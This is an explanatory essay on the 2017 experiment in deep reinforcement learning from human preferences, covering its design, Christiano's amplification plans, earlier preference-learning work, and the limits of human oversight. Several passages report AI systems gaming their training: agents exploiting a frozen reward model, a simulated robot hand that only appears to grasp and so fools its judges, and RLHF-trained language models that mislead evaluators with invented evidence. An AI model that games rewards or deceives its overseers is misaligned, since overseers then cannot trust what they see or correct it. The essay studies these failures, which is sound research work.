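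Comparisons have a drawback too, because they don't record how much better one option is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that choosing between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as choosing between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, their reward model did not learn how much more bringing rescued divers to the surface is worth than shooting another enemy.

The researchers used comparisons mainly because people seemed to make them more consistently than they gave scores. The ablation does not test this, since its scores came from a program that was always exact. The claim is plausible, but it is based on the researchers' experience with human judges, and they published no measurement of it.

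### Endless rallies in Pong

In the remaining ablation, the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues single out this ablation's poor performance. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

The failure probably develops as follows. An untrained agent moves its paddle at random, so most of the early clips show it missing the ball, a few show a lucky return, and hardly any show it winning a point. From these clips, the reward model can learn that a miss is bad and perhaps that a return is good, but almost nothing about winning. The agent then improves until it returns nearly every ball and plays long rallies. No person or program has given feedback on such rallies, but the reward model still assigns a reward to every moment. If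 it gives returns some reward and winning shots none, the agent does best by keeping the rally going, because winning the point would interrupt the returns.

The paper attributes the failure to the early comparisons, which capture only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues emphasise that the reward model can also overestimate the reward in situations it has no feedback about, and that the agent then learns to seek those situations out. Both explanations could apply to Pong. If questions had continued, some pair would eventually have matched a clip of the rally with a clip of a winning shot, and the answer would have raised the predicted reward for winning. This would not have required anyone to notice that the rally was endless, which a 1.7-second clip could not show.

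Every answer in this experiment was correct because a program gave them all, so better judges at the start would not have prevented the rallies. The judgments became inadequate because the agent changed, and the only remedy in the 2017 system is to keep asking for new judgments as the agent changes.

Even after a reward model has seen a whole training run, including skilled play, a new agent can exploit its errors if human feedback stops. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in nine Atari games by freezing the reward model from the most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, although having a good, fixed reward from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and their predicted reward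 kept rising while their real score collapsed. They had found loopholes that the original agents either never reached or could no longer exploit once new comparisons corrected the reward model.

The researchers saw lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. During normal training, the score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong, but later comparisons corrected the problem. So people cannot give all their feedback in advance, and a finished reward model cannot safely replace them when a new agent trains on it. Even continued feedback corrects only errors that judges can see, and OpenAI mentions a robot hand that fooled its judges.

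## The authors' case: a first step towards amplification

Christiano wrote his first post on training AI systems with human evaluations in 2015, two years before the experiment. His essays and slides from before the paper describe the problem, a way to measure progress on it, and most parts of the eventual system. They also show that he hoped to train AI on the judgments of an overseer far slower and more expensive than a contractor judging video clips. That was hopeless as long as every training episode needed its own judgment.

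### The plan before the experiment

In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano starts by noting that some training data stays useful longer than other data. Researchers can train any number of image classifiers on one collection of labelled photographs. Judgments of a system's behaviour go out of date much faster because they concern what one system did at one stage of its training, so researchers need new judgments for each new system and for an existing system once it has changed.

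His example is a program that answers questions. Its designers could train it to reproduce a database of answers written by people, but then it would get no credit for a good answer that differed from the stored one. It would also learn to answer as a person would, so it would not learn to admit ignorance of a common-sense fact that the people who wrote the answers all know. It would not learn to use stiff, mechanical language where that was its clearest way of explaining something, or to do better than those people on questions it found easy. In a longer conversation, users would ask follow-up questions unlike anything in the database. Having people score the program's own answers would reduce these problems, but they would have to keep scoring for as long as the training lasts.

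To reduce that work, Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the program. He called this in some sense "a very straightforward approach", but suspected that making it work well would be difficult and instructive. He left open whether the evaluator should give scores or compare several answers. The only advantage he mentioned for either was that comparisons don't need a scale that somebody has to keep adjusting as the program improves. With scores, an answer that earned eight out of ten early in training may deserve a four later. He also suggested asking people about the most informative cases and trying different kinds of feedback to find the most efficient.

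Apart from the subject matter, this is close to a specification of the 2017 system. The evaluator became the reward model, which learned alongside the agent. It learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, chosen because the predictions about them differed. The search for the most efficient form of feedback also has a counterpart in the trials that led to clips of one to two seconds. However, the reason for using comparisons changed. By 2017 the argument was that people compare more consistently than they score, and the point about rising standards had been dropped.

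Christiano gave two reasons for wanting cheaper feedback. First, many of the approaches to AI control he favoured need a lot of human involvement, and would be more attractive if it cost less. Second, the expense was already hindering research. For example, he knew of no one who had used supervised learning to train a system to explain its decisions, and thought the main difficulty was probably the price of having people judge the explanations. He expected the work to be closely related to ordinary machine-learning research on learning from few labels, and would have been happy to use existing techniques, but did not think they were good enough yet.

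In May 2016 he turned the problem into one with a number attached. His post *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* came out a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set the same problem of learning from a reward that the agent only sometimes sees. Christiano proposed tests on Atari games and on robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that the 2017 experiment also used. The cost of learning a task would be

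N + 1000F

where N is the number of episodes the agent plays and F is the number for which it sees the reward.

Suppose an agent learns a game in 10,000 episodes. If it sees the reward for 20 of them, the total is 10,000 units for the episodes plus 20,000 for the rewards, or 30,000. If it sees the reward every time, the total is 10,000 plus 10,000,000, or about 10 million. An agent that sees fewer rewards will probably need more practice, but with five times as many episodes and the same 20 rewards, the total is 70,000 units, less than a hundredth of the total for seeing every reward.

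Such a test needs no human participants, because the simulator already computes the reward and can provide it when the agent requests it. The factor of 1,000 is an invented figure that represents the expense of a real overseer, which did not yet exist.

### Why a slow overseer must judge rarely

That judge appears more clearly in Christiano's slides from January 2017, *Scalable AI control*. For any AI system that works well, Christiano wants to be able to build an aligned counterpart, one that does what its users want, at nearly the same efficiency, even as the underlying technology improves. If researchers can do this, nobody has a reason to build the unaligned version. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. That leaves a legal and political problem, which is harder the further the researchers fell short.

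Christiano's plan for RL was to "bootstrap" a reward function. An expert first trains a weak agent by demonstrating the task, giving feedback, or letting the agent infer the expert's goals. The expert and the agent then train the next agent together, and the process repeats. Christiano and his co-authors later published this idea under the name "amplification". The slides link to a code sketch of the plan, called ALBA, whose main function, "hopefully_aligned_agent", takes an expert as input.

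Under the heading "Many problems to solve", the slides list what has to go right. An expert must be able to train an agent weaker than herself. The agent must learn robustly, and its learning must be semi-supervised because the expert cannot judge everything. A person working with the agent and extra time must also outperform the agent alone, while remaining aligned. The 2017 experiment addressed the first requirement in an easy setting and semi-supervised learning directly. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) summarised Christiano's work in one line as using semi-supervised learning to depend less on human feedback. Her summary leaves out the bootstrapping, but she worked at DeepMind and later read a draft of the 2017 paper, so at least one person there knew this side of his plans.

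Some arithmetic shows why the plan needs this ingredient. Let one episode of the agent's practice cost 1 unit and one judgment by the overseer cost k units, and let the overseer judge a fraction f of the episodes. Training for N episodes then costs

N + k × f × N = N × (1 + kf)

so oversight adds kf to each unit spent on practice. If k is 100 and f is 0.5 percent, kf is 0.5, and training costs half as much again as it would with a free reward function. An overseer who judged every episode would make it 101 times as expensive. Few developers would pay that for an aligned system if a rival could skip it.

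Christiano's 2016 measure is the same formula with k set to 1,000. In the example with 20 labelled episodes out of 10,000, f is 0.2 percent and kf is 2, so the total came to three times the number of episodes. To reduce the overhead to 50 percent with the same k, the agent would have to learn from five labelled episodes in 10,000.

An amplified overseer makes k large by design. Suppose a person consults 100 copies of the agent before judging an episode, and each consultation uses about as much computation as the episode. Then k is at least 100, even without counting her own time. Faster computers don't help, because they make the episode and the consultations cheaper by the same factor. If the person judges unaided, k falls as agents become more expensive to run, because her time costs less by comparison. The problem of rare judgments might therefore fade for ordinary human feedback, but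 it would remain with amplification, where researchers can reduce kf mainly by reducing f.

The formula somewhat favors sparse feedback because it holds N fixed. If judging only 0.5 percent of episodes doubled the practice an agent needed, training would cost three times as much as ordinary RL, instead of one and a half times. The formula also doesn't measure quality. A small f is useful only if the reward model predicts rewards well between judgments, and the endless rallies in Pong show that it may not.

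Amplification doesn't need a reward model, since an agent could imitate the amplified overseer instead. Christiano's slides list imitation as an option, and the 2018 experiments used it, so pairwise comparisons were one choice among several. But an amplified overseer's answer takes as much work to produce when the agent copies it as when it serves as a judgment, so a method based on imitation also has to manage with few answers. Amplification needed evidence that training on rare judgments works at all.

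The 2017 results look impressive in this light. Christiano and colleagues report in the conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. If that fraction held for an overseer who cost 100 times as much as the behaviour she judged, oversight would add only 10 percent to the cost of training.

### An argument aimed at sceptics

Christiano explained his reasons for the project in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to have people, perhaps helped by AI systems, rate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and possibly fail altogether, because consequences are hard to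 evaluate and a system might behave well for a long time, then cause trouble too quickly for anyone to step in. He became interested in amplification and adversarial training because he wanted to overcome such difficulties. In adversarial training, researchers look for situations where a system misbehaves and train it on those.

Christiano could interest few people in any of this. Before 2017, he writes, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many of those working on alignment, thought that training AI on time-consuming human evaluations was impractical for "more boring reasons", namely that it would take too much human time. They therefore had no reason to worry about problems that would arise only if the method worked. Christiano and his colleagues also couldn't skip to a more ambitious method, because every such method also had to learn from time-consuming feedback.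 For him, the experiment would supply a part that amplification needed and give other researchers a reason to think about the problems that amplification was meant to solve.

When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered running the project with synthetic feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers given by a program. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling.

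This exchange fits the reading well. Synthetic feedback was enough for the argument about kf, but a program that looks up the true reward won't persuade someone who doubts that an agent can be trained on human evaluations. Using human feedback made the experiment more persuasive, but it probably also made it easier to see the paper as being about human preferences and to miss that the judge could be something other than a person.

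Christiano also argues more generally that researchers should implement basic solutions before working on harder problems. If nobody has yet implemented learning from feedback, or seen a particular problem occur, it is hard to justify studying that problem on the grounds that learning from feedback would not fix it. He also thinks that much earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from feedback required a prohibitive amount of data. On that view, a negative result in 2017 would have been useful too. If the agents had needed judgments on half of their behaviour, amplification would have looked far less promising for RL, and the alternatives would have looked more promising.

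Christiano disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk, on a related point. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that people can build complicated things in small steps, and that some of the dismissed plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. The 2017 system, with its three processes and changing reward, is modest evidence for his view. But no step in that system made the overseer stronger, and success with Atari games is weak evidence about whether such a step will work.

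Christiano wrote the 2023 post to defend the research against critics who think it did more harm than good by making AI systems more useful. He had an obvious interest in presenting it as one step in a considered plan, and people often remember their plans as neater than they were. The earlier documents make this less of a worry, because they were written without hindsight. He had proposed the evaluator, the tests and the measure of cost before he joined OpenAI, and semi-supervised learning was on his list of problems in January 2017. In the post, he also writes that he had hoped to build a prototype of amplification with language models by about the end of 2018.

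### What the other authors wanted

In the published paper, Christiano and colleagues argue instead from the difficulty of writing reward functions. They want a solution that does four things: handles tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but perhaps not demonstrate it, allows non-experts to teach agents, scales to large problems, and uses little feedback. The last of these is what amplification most needs from the experiment. Teaching by non-experts has little to do with amplification, which tries to make the overseer as capable as possible. The paper does not describe an overseer helped by copies of the agent, and it cites none of Christiano's essays.

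The paper still contains traces of his programme. In the abstract, the authors present the result as a reduction in the cost of human oversight, large enough to make it practical for the most advanced RL systems of the time. In the conclusion, they hope that learning from human preferences will eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems can serve complex human values instead of simple goals. This is very close to the requirement in the slides that an aligned system be nearly as efficient as its rival. A reader who knew the slides would recognise the similarity, but few readers of a machine-learning conference paper would have known them.

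The paper may have left out amplification because it was an unbuilt proposal, and reviewers could reasonably have asked why it belonged in a paper about Atari games. Leaving it out was sensible if the aim was to win over researchers who had no interest in such proposals. But OpenAI's blog post, which Christiano wrote with Amodei and Alex Ray, did not have to satisfy conference reviewers. It too presents the method as a way to remove the need for hand-written goals, and it calls for further reductions in feedback without mentioning how they might help an overseer whose judgments take a lot of work to produce.

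Amodei gave his own reasons a few weeks later, in an interview that Wiblin (2017) published as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run, he said, but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He had been trying to change their minds, first with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now with the paper on human preferences. His approach was to find a problem in present-day systems that resembled a worry about future ones, and run experiments on it. He distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could check against results.

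He placed the paper under both reward hacking and scalable oversight, which he called scalable supervision. But he explained the need for the method mostly by talking about goals too complex to program, such as holding a good conversation, or being a helpful personal assistant who doesn't pass private information to the user's boss. He described the whole method to Wiblin without mentioning amplification.

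Amodei was also relaxed about whether the work would lead anywhere. Some colleagues had told him that it was ordinary machine learning and that they didn't see how it connected to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He responded by writing another paper showing the connection. He accepted that the systems people eventually built might be so different that the work had no bearing on safety, and said he would be happy enough in that case, since it would mean that nobody could have started earlier. He called the paper "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem. His view supports the experiment as a first step, though he was less definite than Christiano about what the next step should be. But he co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification with Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, so by then he was willing to put his name to that direction.

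Leike and colleagues at DeepMind emphasized who could do the teaching. They introduced the system as one that lets people with no technical experience teach an agent a complex goal. For further work, they suggested reducing the amount of feedback and letting people give it in ordinary language. These changes would make the system easier for ordinary people to use but would not improve their judgment.

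Leike made the same case in March 2018, when Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him for *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He said the longer-term vision concerned what objective to give an AGI once someone builds one. He described the experiment as a small step towards learning what people value, or what the buyer of a household robot would want it to do, from feedback that is easy to give and requires no knowledge of RL. He wanted to go beyond choosing between clips, for instance by letting people mark the part of a video they liked and the part they didn't. His open questions were how much feedback the system needs, whether that amount can fall over time, and how the system could determine when to request more.

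These are questions about f, and they mattered as much to Leike as to Christiano, who needed the answers for a different kind of overseer. A household robot whose owner has ten minutes to spare and an agent whose overseer takes a day over each verdict both have to learn from few judgments. This shared problem probably explains why researchers at the two laboratories could write the paper together without agreeing on what should follow it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Leike and other DeepMind researchers made reward learning the starting point of their own research programme.

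This reading of why Christiano started the project is about as well supported as such accounts get. It is partly right for Amodei, who wanted a first step and later helped with the next one, but in 2017 he cared at least as much about showing that safety research could produce experiments. The DeepMind authors gave a different purpose, and they contributed too much to the work for Christiano's plan to be treated as the whole team's. Someone who knew the experiment only from the paper and the two blog posts could not have known that it was meant to lead to amplification.

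## The case that it was older preference learning on a larger scale

Other researchers had been training agents on human judgments for years before the 2017 experiment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows a third, by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. The field, preference-based reinforcement learning, already had a preliminary survey by 2013. Its researchers mostly wanted to teach robots without writing reward functions. On this reading, the 2017 paper took its methods from that field and applied them on a larger scale.

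### Ranking whole runs

Akrour's group, at Université Paris-Sud, came to the problem through swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots work together on a task. An expert may know what the swarm should do without knowing how each robot should behave, and so cannot write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate the right behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked the expert only for rankings. The robot runs a policy from start to finish, and the expert ranks this run against earlier ones. The system uses the rankings to estimate how good any run is. The robot then searches for a policy that scores well on the estimate and differs from those the expert has seen, and the cycle repeats.

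The estimate is simple. The system sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, so that one cluster might contain all the moments when the robot is turning beside a wall. It describes a run by the fraction of time spent in each cluster, and scores it as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where the f's are the fractions and the w's are weights chosen so that preferred runs score higher. Suppose there are two clusters, with weights of 2 and −1. A run that divides its time 60 to 40 between them scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, while one that divides it 30 to 70 scores 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1.

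The 2011 method's weighted sum of time fractions is close to the 2017 formula. It equals the average, over every step of the run, of the weight for what the robot is doing at that step. The weights therefore work as a reward function, and both methods assume that people judge behaviour by adding up the value of its moments. The 2011 method took the reward from a table with one entry per cluster, while the 2017 method used a neural network.

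In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze. It first reached the far end after showing the expert an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 when the search used only the expert's rankings, without a learned estimate. In another test, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned estimate made the search about ten times faster. In both tests, a program imitating the expert did the ranking, with no person involved. In the maze, for instance, it preferred the run that got closer to the end.

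A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved how the system chooses which run to show the expert. Many sets of weights usually fit the rankings collected so far. Under each set, the system takes the higher of the candidate run's score and the best previous run's score, then averages the results. Suppose the best run so far scores 6 under every set of weights. A safe candidate that always scores 7 has an average of 7. A risky candidate that scores 10 under half of the sets and 0 under the rest has an average of 8, because the old run's 6 counts wherever the new run scores 0, so the system shows the expert the risky one.

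The method was tested on two standard problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, it needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited this paper as an example of how a system should ideally choose its questions, but they used a cruder method to choose their own.

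### Short clips and live ratings

Ranking whole runs takes a lot of watching. A run in the maze lasted 2,000 steps, and the expert's answer did not indicate which steps had made the run better or worse. Akrour and colleagues had already noted in 2011 that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an expert compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and argued that such pairs are easier for an expert to assess. Contractors made very nearly the same comparison in 2017. The 2012 clips lasted ten or twenty steps in three of the four tasks and a few seconds in the fourth, balancing a bicycle. Both clips in a pair began from the same situation, so any difference between them was due to the agent's behaviour.

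Unlike the 2017 system, Wilson and colleagues' system searched for a policy directly, without learning a reward function. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that comes closer to what this policy would have done. The system kept a sample of policies that fitted the answers so far. One of its two ways of choosing questions was to draw two policies from the sample and query the expert when they would behave differently from the same starting point. The 2017 system applied much the same idea to reward models. Christiano and colleagues also cite a 2014 robotics paper, *Active Reward Learning* by Christian Daniel and colleagues, as similar in using the uncertainty of the reward estimate to decide what to ask.

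Choosing questions carefully helped Wilson and colleagues a great deal in some tasks. For the car on the hill, 50 comparisons chosen by their more selective method worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but the choice made little difference for the bicycle and a swinging two-link robot. Selecting questions helped the 2017 system much less, and in some tasks it made the results worse. One likely reason is that Wilson's system could start the simulator from any state and generate the clips it needed, whereas the 2017 system could only choose among clips of its agent's recent behavior. Random questions were also unusually poor in the hill task, because many of the randomly drawn policies behaved almost identically.

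Choosing starting states freely requires some knowledge of which ones are worth looking at. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues used only starting positions close to balance, because the bicycle would have fallen from most others under any policy. Christiano and colleagues gave up the shared starting point because a randomly chosen state of a complex simulation is usually one the agent could never reach. Their contractors therefore needed instructions to ignore a lucky start.

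The expert in all four of Wilson's tasks was again a program. Meanwhile, people had been teaching agents in a separate line of work that goes back at least to *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008). A trainer watches the agent live and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The system learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. In Tetris, agents trained this way cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, reaching that level about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. Knox and Stone (2009) report in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that people with no technical background could do the training. Their instructions allowed trainers about 15 minutes, after some practice.

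TAMER learned a model of human judgment from real human teachers, but it did not use RL. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead, so the agent can do whatever it expects the trainer to approve of. This makes learning fast, but the trainer has to know which moves are good. The 2017 contractors only had to recognise good results on the screen, and the RL algorithm learned which earlier actions led to them. This difference matters more as tasks get harder, because a person may know that one car has overtaken another without knowing which steering movements made it possible.

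Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, though they had not tested this. Christiano later cited the same problem as a reason to prefer comparisons over scores.

### What changed with scale

Christiano and colleagues describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning (RL), which uses large neural networks, and learning much more complex behaviours. They say they offer "the first evidence that these techniques can be economically scaled up" to the best RL systems of the time. They do not claim to have invented learning from comparisons.

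The 2017 tasks were much larger. According to the 2017 paper, Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while some of the 2017 robots had dozens. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) used grid worlds of at most 25 squares. An Atari agent has to learn from screen images, and it almost never sees the same sequence of four screens twice.

Christiano and colleagues add that the older methods relied on hand-written features. This is unfair to the 2011 and 2012 papers, whose clusters came automatically from the robot's own readings. Akrour and colleagues stress that their description of behaviour needs no knowledge of the task. But automatic clusters would not have worked for Atari either. The number of clusters can grow exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the readings vary, which Akrour and colleagues called the main limitation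 of their method. If a system distinguishes ten levels of each quantity, four quantities give 10,000 combinations and twelve give a trillion. Faster computers alone would not have made the 2011 method work on Atari. Atari required a reward model that could generalise between similar images, and the adjustments that keep such a model working while the agent learns.

Christiano and colleagues report that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments used, but needed less than ten times as much human time. Comparing two clips therefore took less than a tenth of the time needed to compare whole runs, though the total human effort still went up. Programs had answered most of the questions in the older experiments, so the human time given for those experiments is largely an estimate of what people would have needed. Each comparison took less time because the clips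 were short, and Wilson and colleagues had already recommended short clips for the expert's convenience.

The 2017 system used people for thousands of comparisons, and it had to allow for contractors getting even obvious pairs wrong. The simulated experts could not test this. In *Programming by Feedback*, the simulated user makes mistakes only when the difference in quality between two runs is within a certain limit.

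One finding about mistakes from the 2014 experiments still seems relevant. When the system assumed that its user was less competent than they really were, the user made more mistakes. Akrour and colleagues explain that such a system learns more slowly, so it keeps presenting poor runs that are hard to tell apart.

### Credit and evidence

Later researchers often describe the 2017 paper's place in this history differently from how the paper itself does. *RLNVR* (2025), which proposes a way to train language models on noisy real-world signals, calls the 2017 team the pioneers of RLHF and credits them with showing that a system can learn preferences from comparisons instead of ratings. Akrour and colleagues had shown that in 2011, at least with simulated experts. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, more accurately lists the 2017 work under "early preference-based RL" that others then adapted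 to language. Both are brief background passages, and neither mentions work on learning from human preferences before 2017, so a reader who relied on them would think the field began with OpenAI and DeepMind.

By 2014, researchers had published methods for learning from comparisons, comparing short clips, choosing informative questions and allowing for mistakes. Their reasons were also similar to those in the introduction of the 2017 paper. Akrour, for example, described an expert who can judge a behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a reward for it. The view that the 2017 experiment was older preference learning on a larger scale is right about where the algorithm came from.

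This case is less convincing as a reason to think that the experiment had little to teach about oversight. The machine-learning researchers who told Christiano that training on human evaluations would take too much time could have accepted every result described here without changing their minds. A method that balances a pole after two comparisons, as *Programming by Feedback* reports, might need two million for Atari. In the same paper, a small humanoid robot called Nao learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when the robot had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20. The second target was also twice as many moves away, so the number of states may not fully explain the increase, but the number of comparisons could easily have risen steeply on harder tasks. Seven Atari games turned out to take several thousand comparisons, with mixed results, which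 the older experiments could not have predicted.

This evidence about how much human effort oversight takes would be just as good if it had come from researchers with no interest in oversight, and such researchers might well have produced it. In September 2017, three months after the paper appeared, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended live ratings to agents with high-dimensional observations. Peter Stone, who had developed the original TAMER with Knox, co-wrote it. Preference learning was probably going to be combined with deep RL at about this time anyway, so Christiano's plans for amplification are a better explanation of why he did the work than of why it became possible.

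## The case that it left the hard part of oversight untested

Human judgment can fail as a way of supervising an AI system because it costs too much to collect or because it is wrong. A judge may be wrong because they can't follow what the system did, or because its behaviour looks better than it is. A critic can accept all of the 2017 experiment's findings about cost and still object that it barely tested the problem of wrong judgments.

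The experiment varied the number of judgments, but not how hard the behaviour was to judge. A backflip and one car overtaking another are both easy to recognise. Most of the tasks also had a true score, so the researchers could check afterwards whether the judgments had taught an agent the wrong behaviour. The method is meant for tasks with no score, where its users cannot make this check.

Some design choices kept the judges' limitations out of the experiment. For example, Christiano and colleagues dropped the robots' penalty for strong joint forces because judges could not see those forces. This is reasonable for testing whether people can convey a goal they can see, but the owner of a real robot may well care about forces that wear out its motors. Keeping the penalty in the true score would have shown what an agent does about the part of a goal that its judges cannot observe. Their test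 of single-frame robot clips also replaced human judges with a program that knew the true reward and could not be confused by a short clip.

The system allowed only for random mistakes. Suppose one clip shows worse behaviour than another but looks better, so 80 percent of people choose it. The formula for comparisons then gives the worse clip a lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, in predicted reward. Cheap feedback makes it possible to collect more answers, but because most judges share the error, more answers make that figure more precise without reducing it. The correction for careless answers raises the lead to 1.61, because it treats some of the people who chose correctly as having pressed a key at random.

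### The robot hand

OpenAI's researchers encountered a shared error of this kind. OpenAI's June 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people comparing the clips approved. This task is not among the paper's eight graded robot tasks or its three new behaviours.

The agent didn't need any notion of a judge to learn this. Early in training, the hand probably waved about, and people would have preferred clips in which it came near the object. On a flat screen, a hand near the object can look the same as one well in front of it. Each time someone preferred a clip in which the hand covered the object, the reward model would have learned to score that image higher. The agent could then earn the reward by grasping the object or, much more easily, by stopping the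 hand anywhere between the object and the camera.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily estimate depth. The learning method did not have to change, because the evaluators' ordinary preferences were then enough to correct the hand's behavior.

But somebody first had to notice that the hand was holding nothing. The system would not have flagged the error, since the predicted reward was high and people's answers agreed with it. New comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake, whereas new comparisons would have corrected the reward model behind the endless Pong rallies. The designers knew what a grasp is and could work out why the image was misleading. If they had been as unable as their evaluators to see that the grasp was false, they would have had no reason to draw the lines.

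Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a judge sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. The reward model therefore learns the judge's estimate of a behaviour's value. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0, and a judge who sees the hand covering the object thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the hand is holding it. A real grasp and a hovering hand then both look worth 7, so the agent has no reason to learn to grasp, which is harder. The white lines move the judge's estimate close to 100 percent for a grasp and close to zero for a miss, so the two no longer look equally good.

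Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, the policy has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the judge overestimates the policy by more than they would overestimate the best one. The other is overjustification, where the policy gives up some real value to make its good work more visible. In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant program installing software learns to hide error messages from the user, who tends to assume that all went well if no errors appear. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from judges with consistent beliefs, so these failures don't come from a shortage of feedback.

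They also show that the problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves in every situation and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. They call this case unrealistic, but it fits the example of the hand, where the same pictures no longer fooled the researchers once they knew that the agent tended to hover.

### Confused judges in Qbert

In Qbert, where human feedback failed most clearly, the short clips probably confused people even though no agent had learned to exploit them. This is a milder failure than the hand. A confused judge who guesses gives the reward model little to learn from, so the agent plays badly, which anyone can see from watching it or from the game's score. Longer clips might have fixed the problem, since the researchers found that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare. Qbert shows that honest judges with written instructions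 can fall short even on a simple video game, but the evidence is one training run, and nobody measured how often the contractors' answers were wrong.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide these bad judgments into tractable and fundamental problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard survey of the method's weaknesses. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class careless mistakes as tractable, along with the robot hand, which they treat as a case of judges seeing only part of the situation. They class as fundamental the problem that people cannot judge some tasks well even with full information and plenty of time, and the problem that people can be misled. For the first, they cite an experiment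 in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

The hand's failure could go under either heading, since people lacked information and the agent's behaviour misled them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is not sharp. The failure was tractable because the hand's designers understood grasping better than their evaluators could from the screen. The same failure looks fundamental when nobody can judge the behaviour better than the evaluators.

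### Models trained on approval

Judging a language model's output is much harder than judging the movement of a robot leg, and researchers have used language models to test whether training on approval produces misleading answers. The best-known attempt is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They used one model that answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another that wrote short programs. They trained both by RLHF and asked people to judge output from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about the passages, with three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code and write their own tests.

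The evaluators approved of more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs, and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the passages, depending on the reward model. Wen and colleagues then looked at cases in which the old and new models were both wrong, and counted how often people accepted the wrong answer:

| Training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
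|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model trained for the task, people's verdicts on the passages were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test their evaluators wrote.

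Part of this evidence has since been seriously challenged. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Because the model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could teach little except how to sound convincing. When they reran the experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time.

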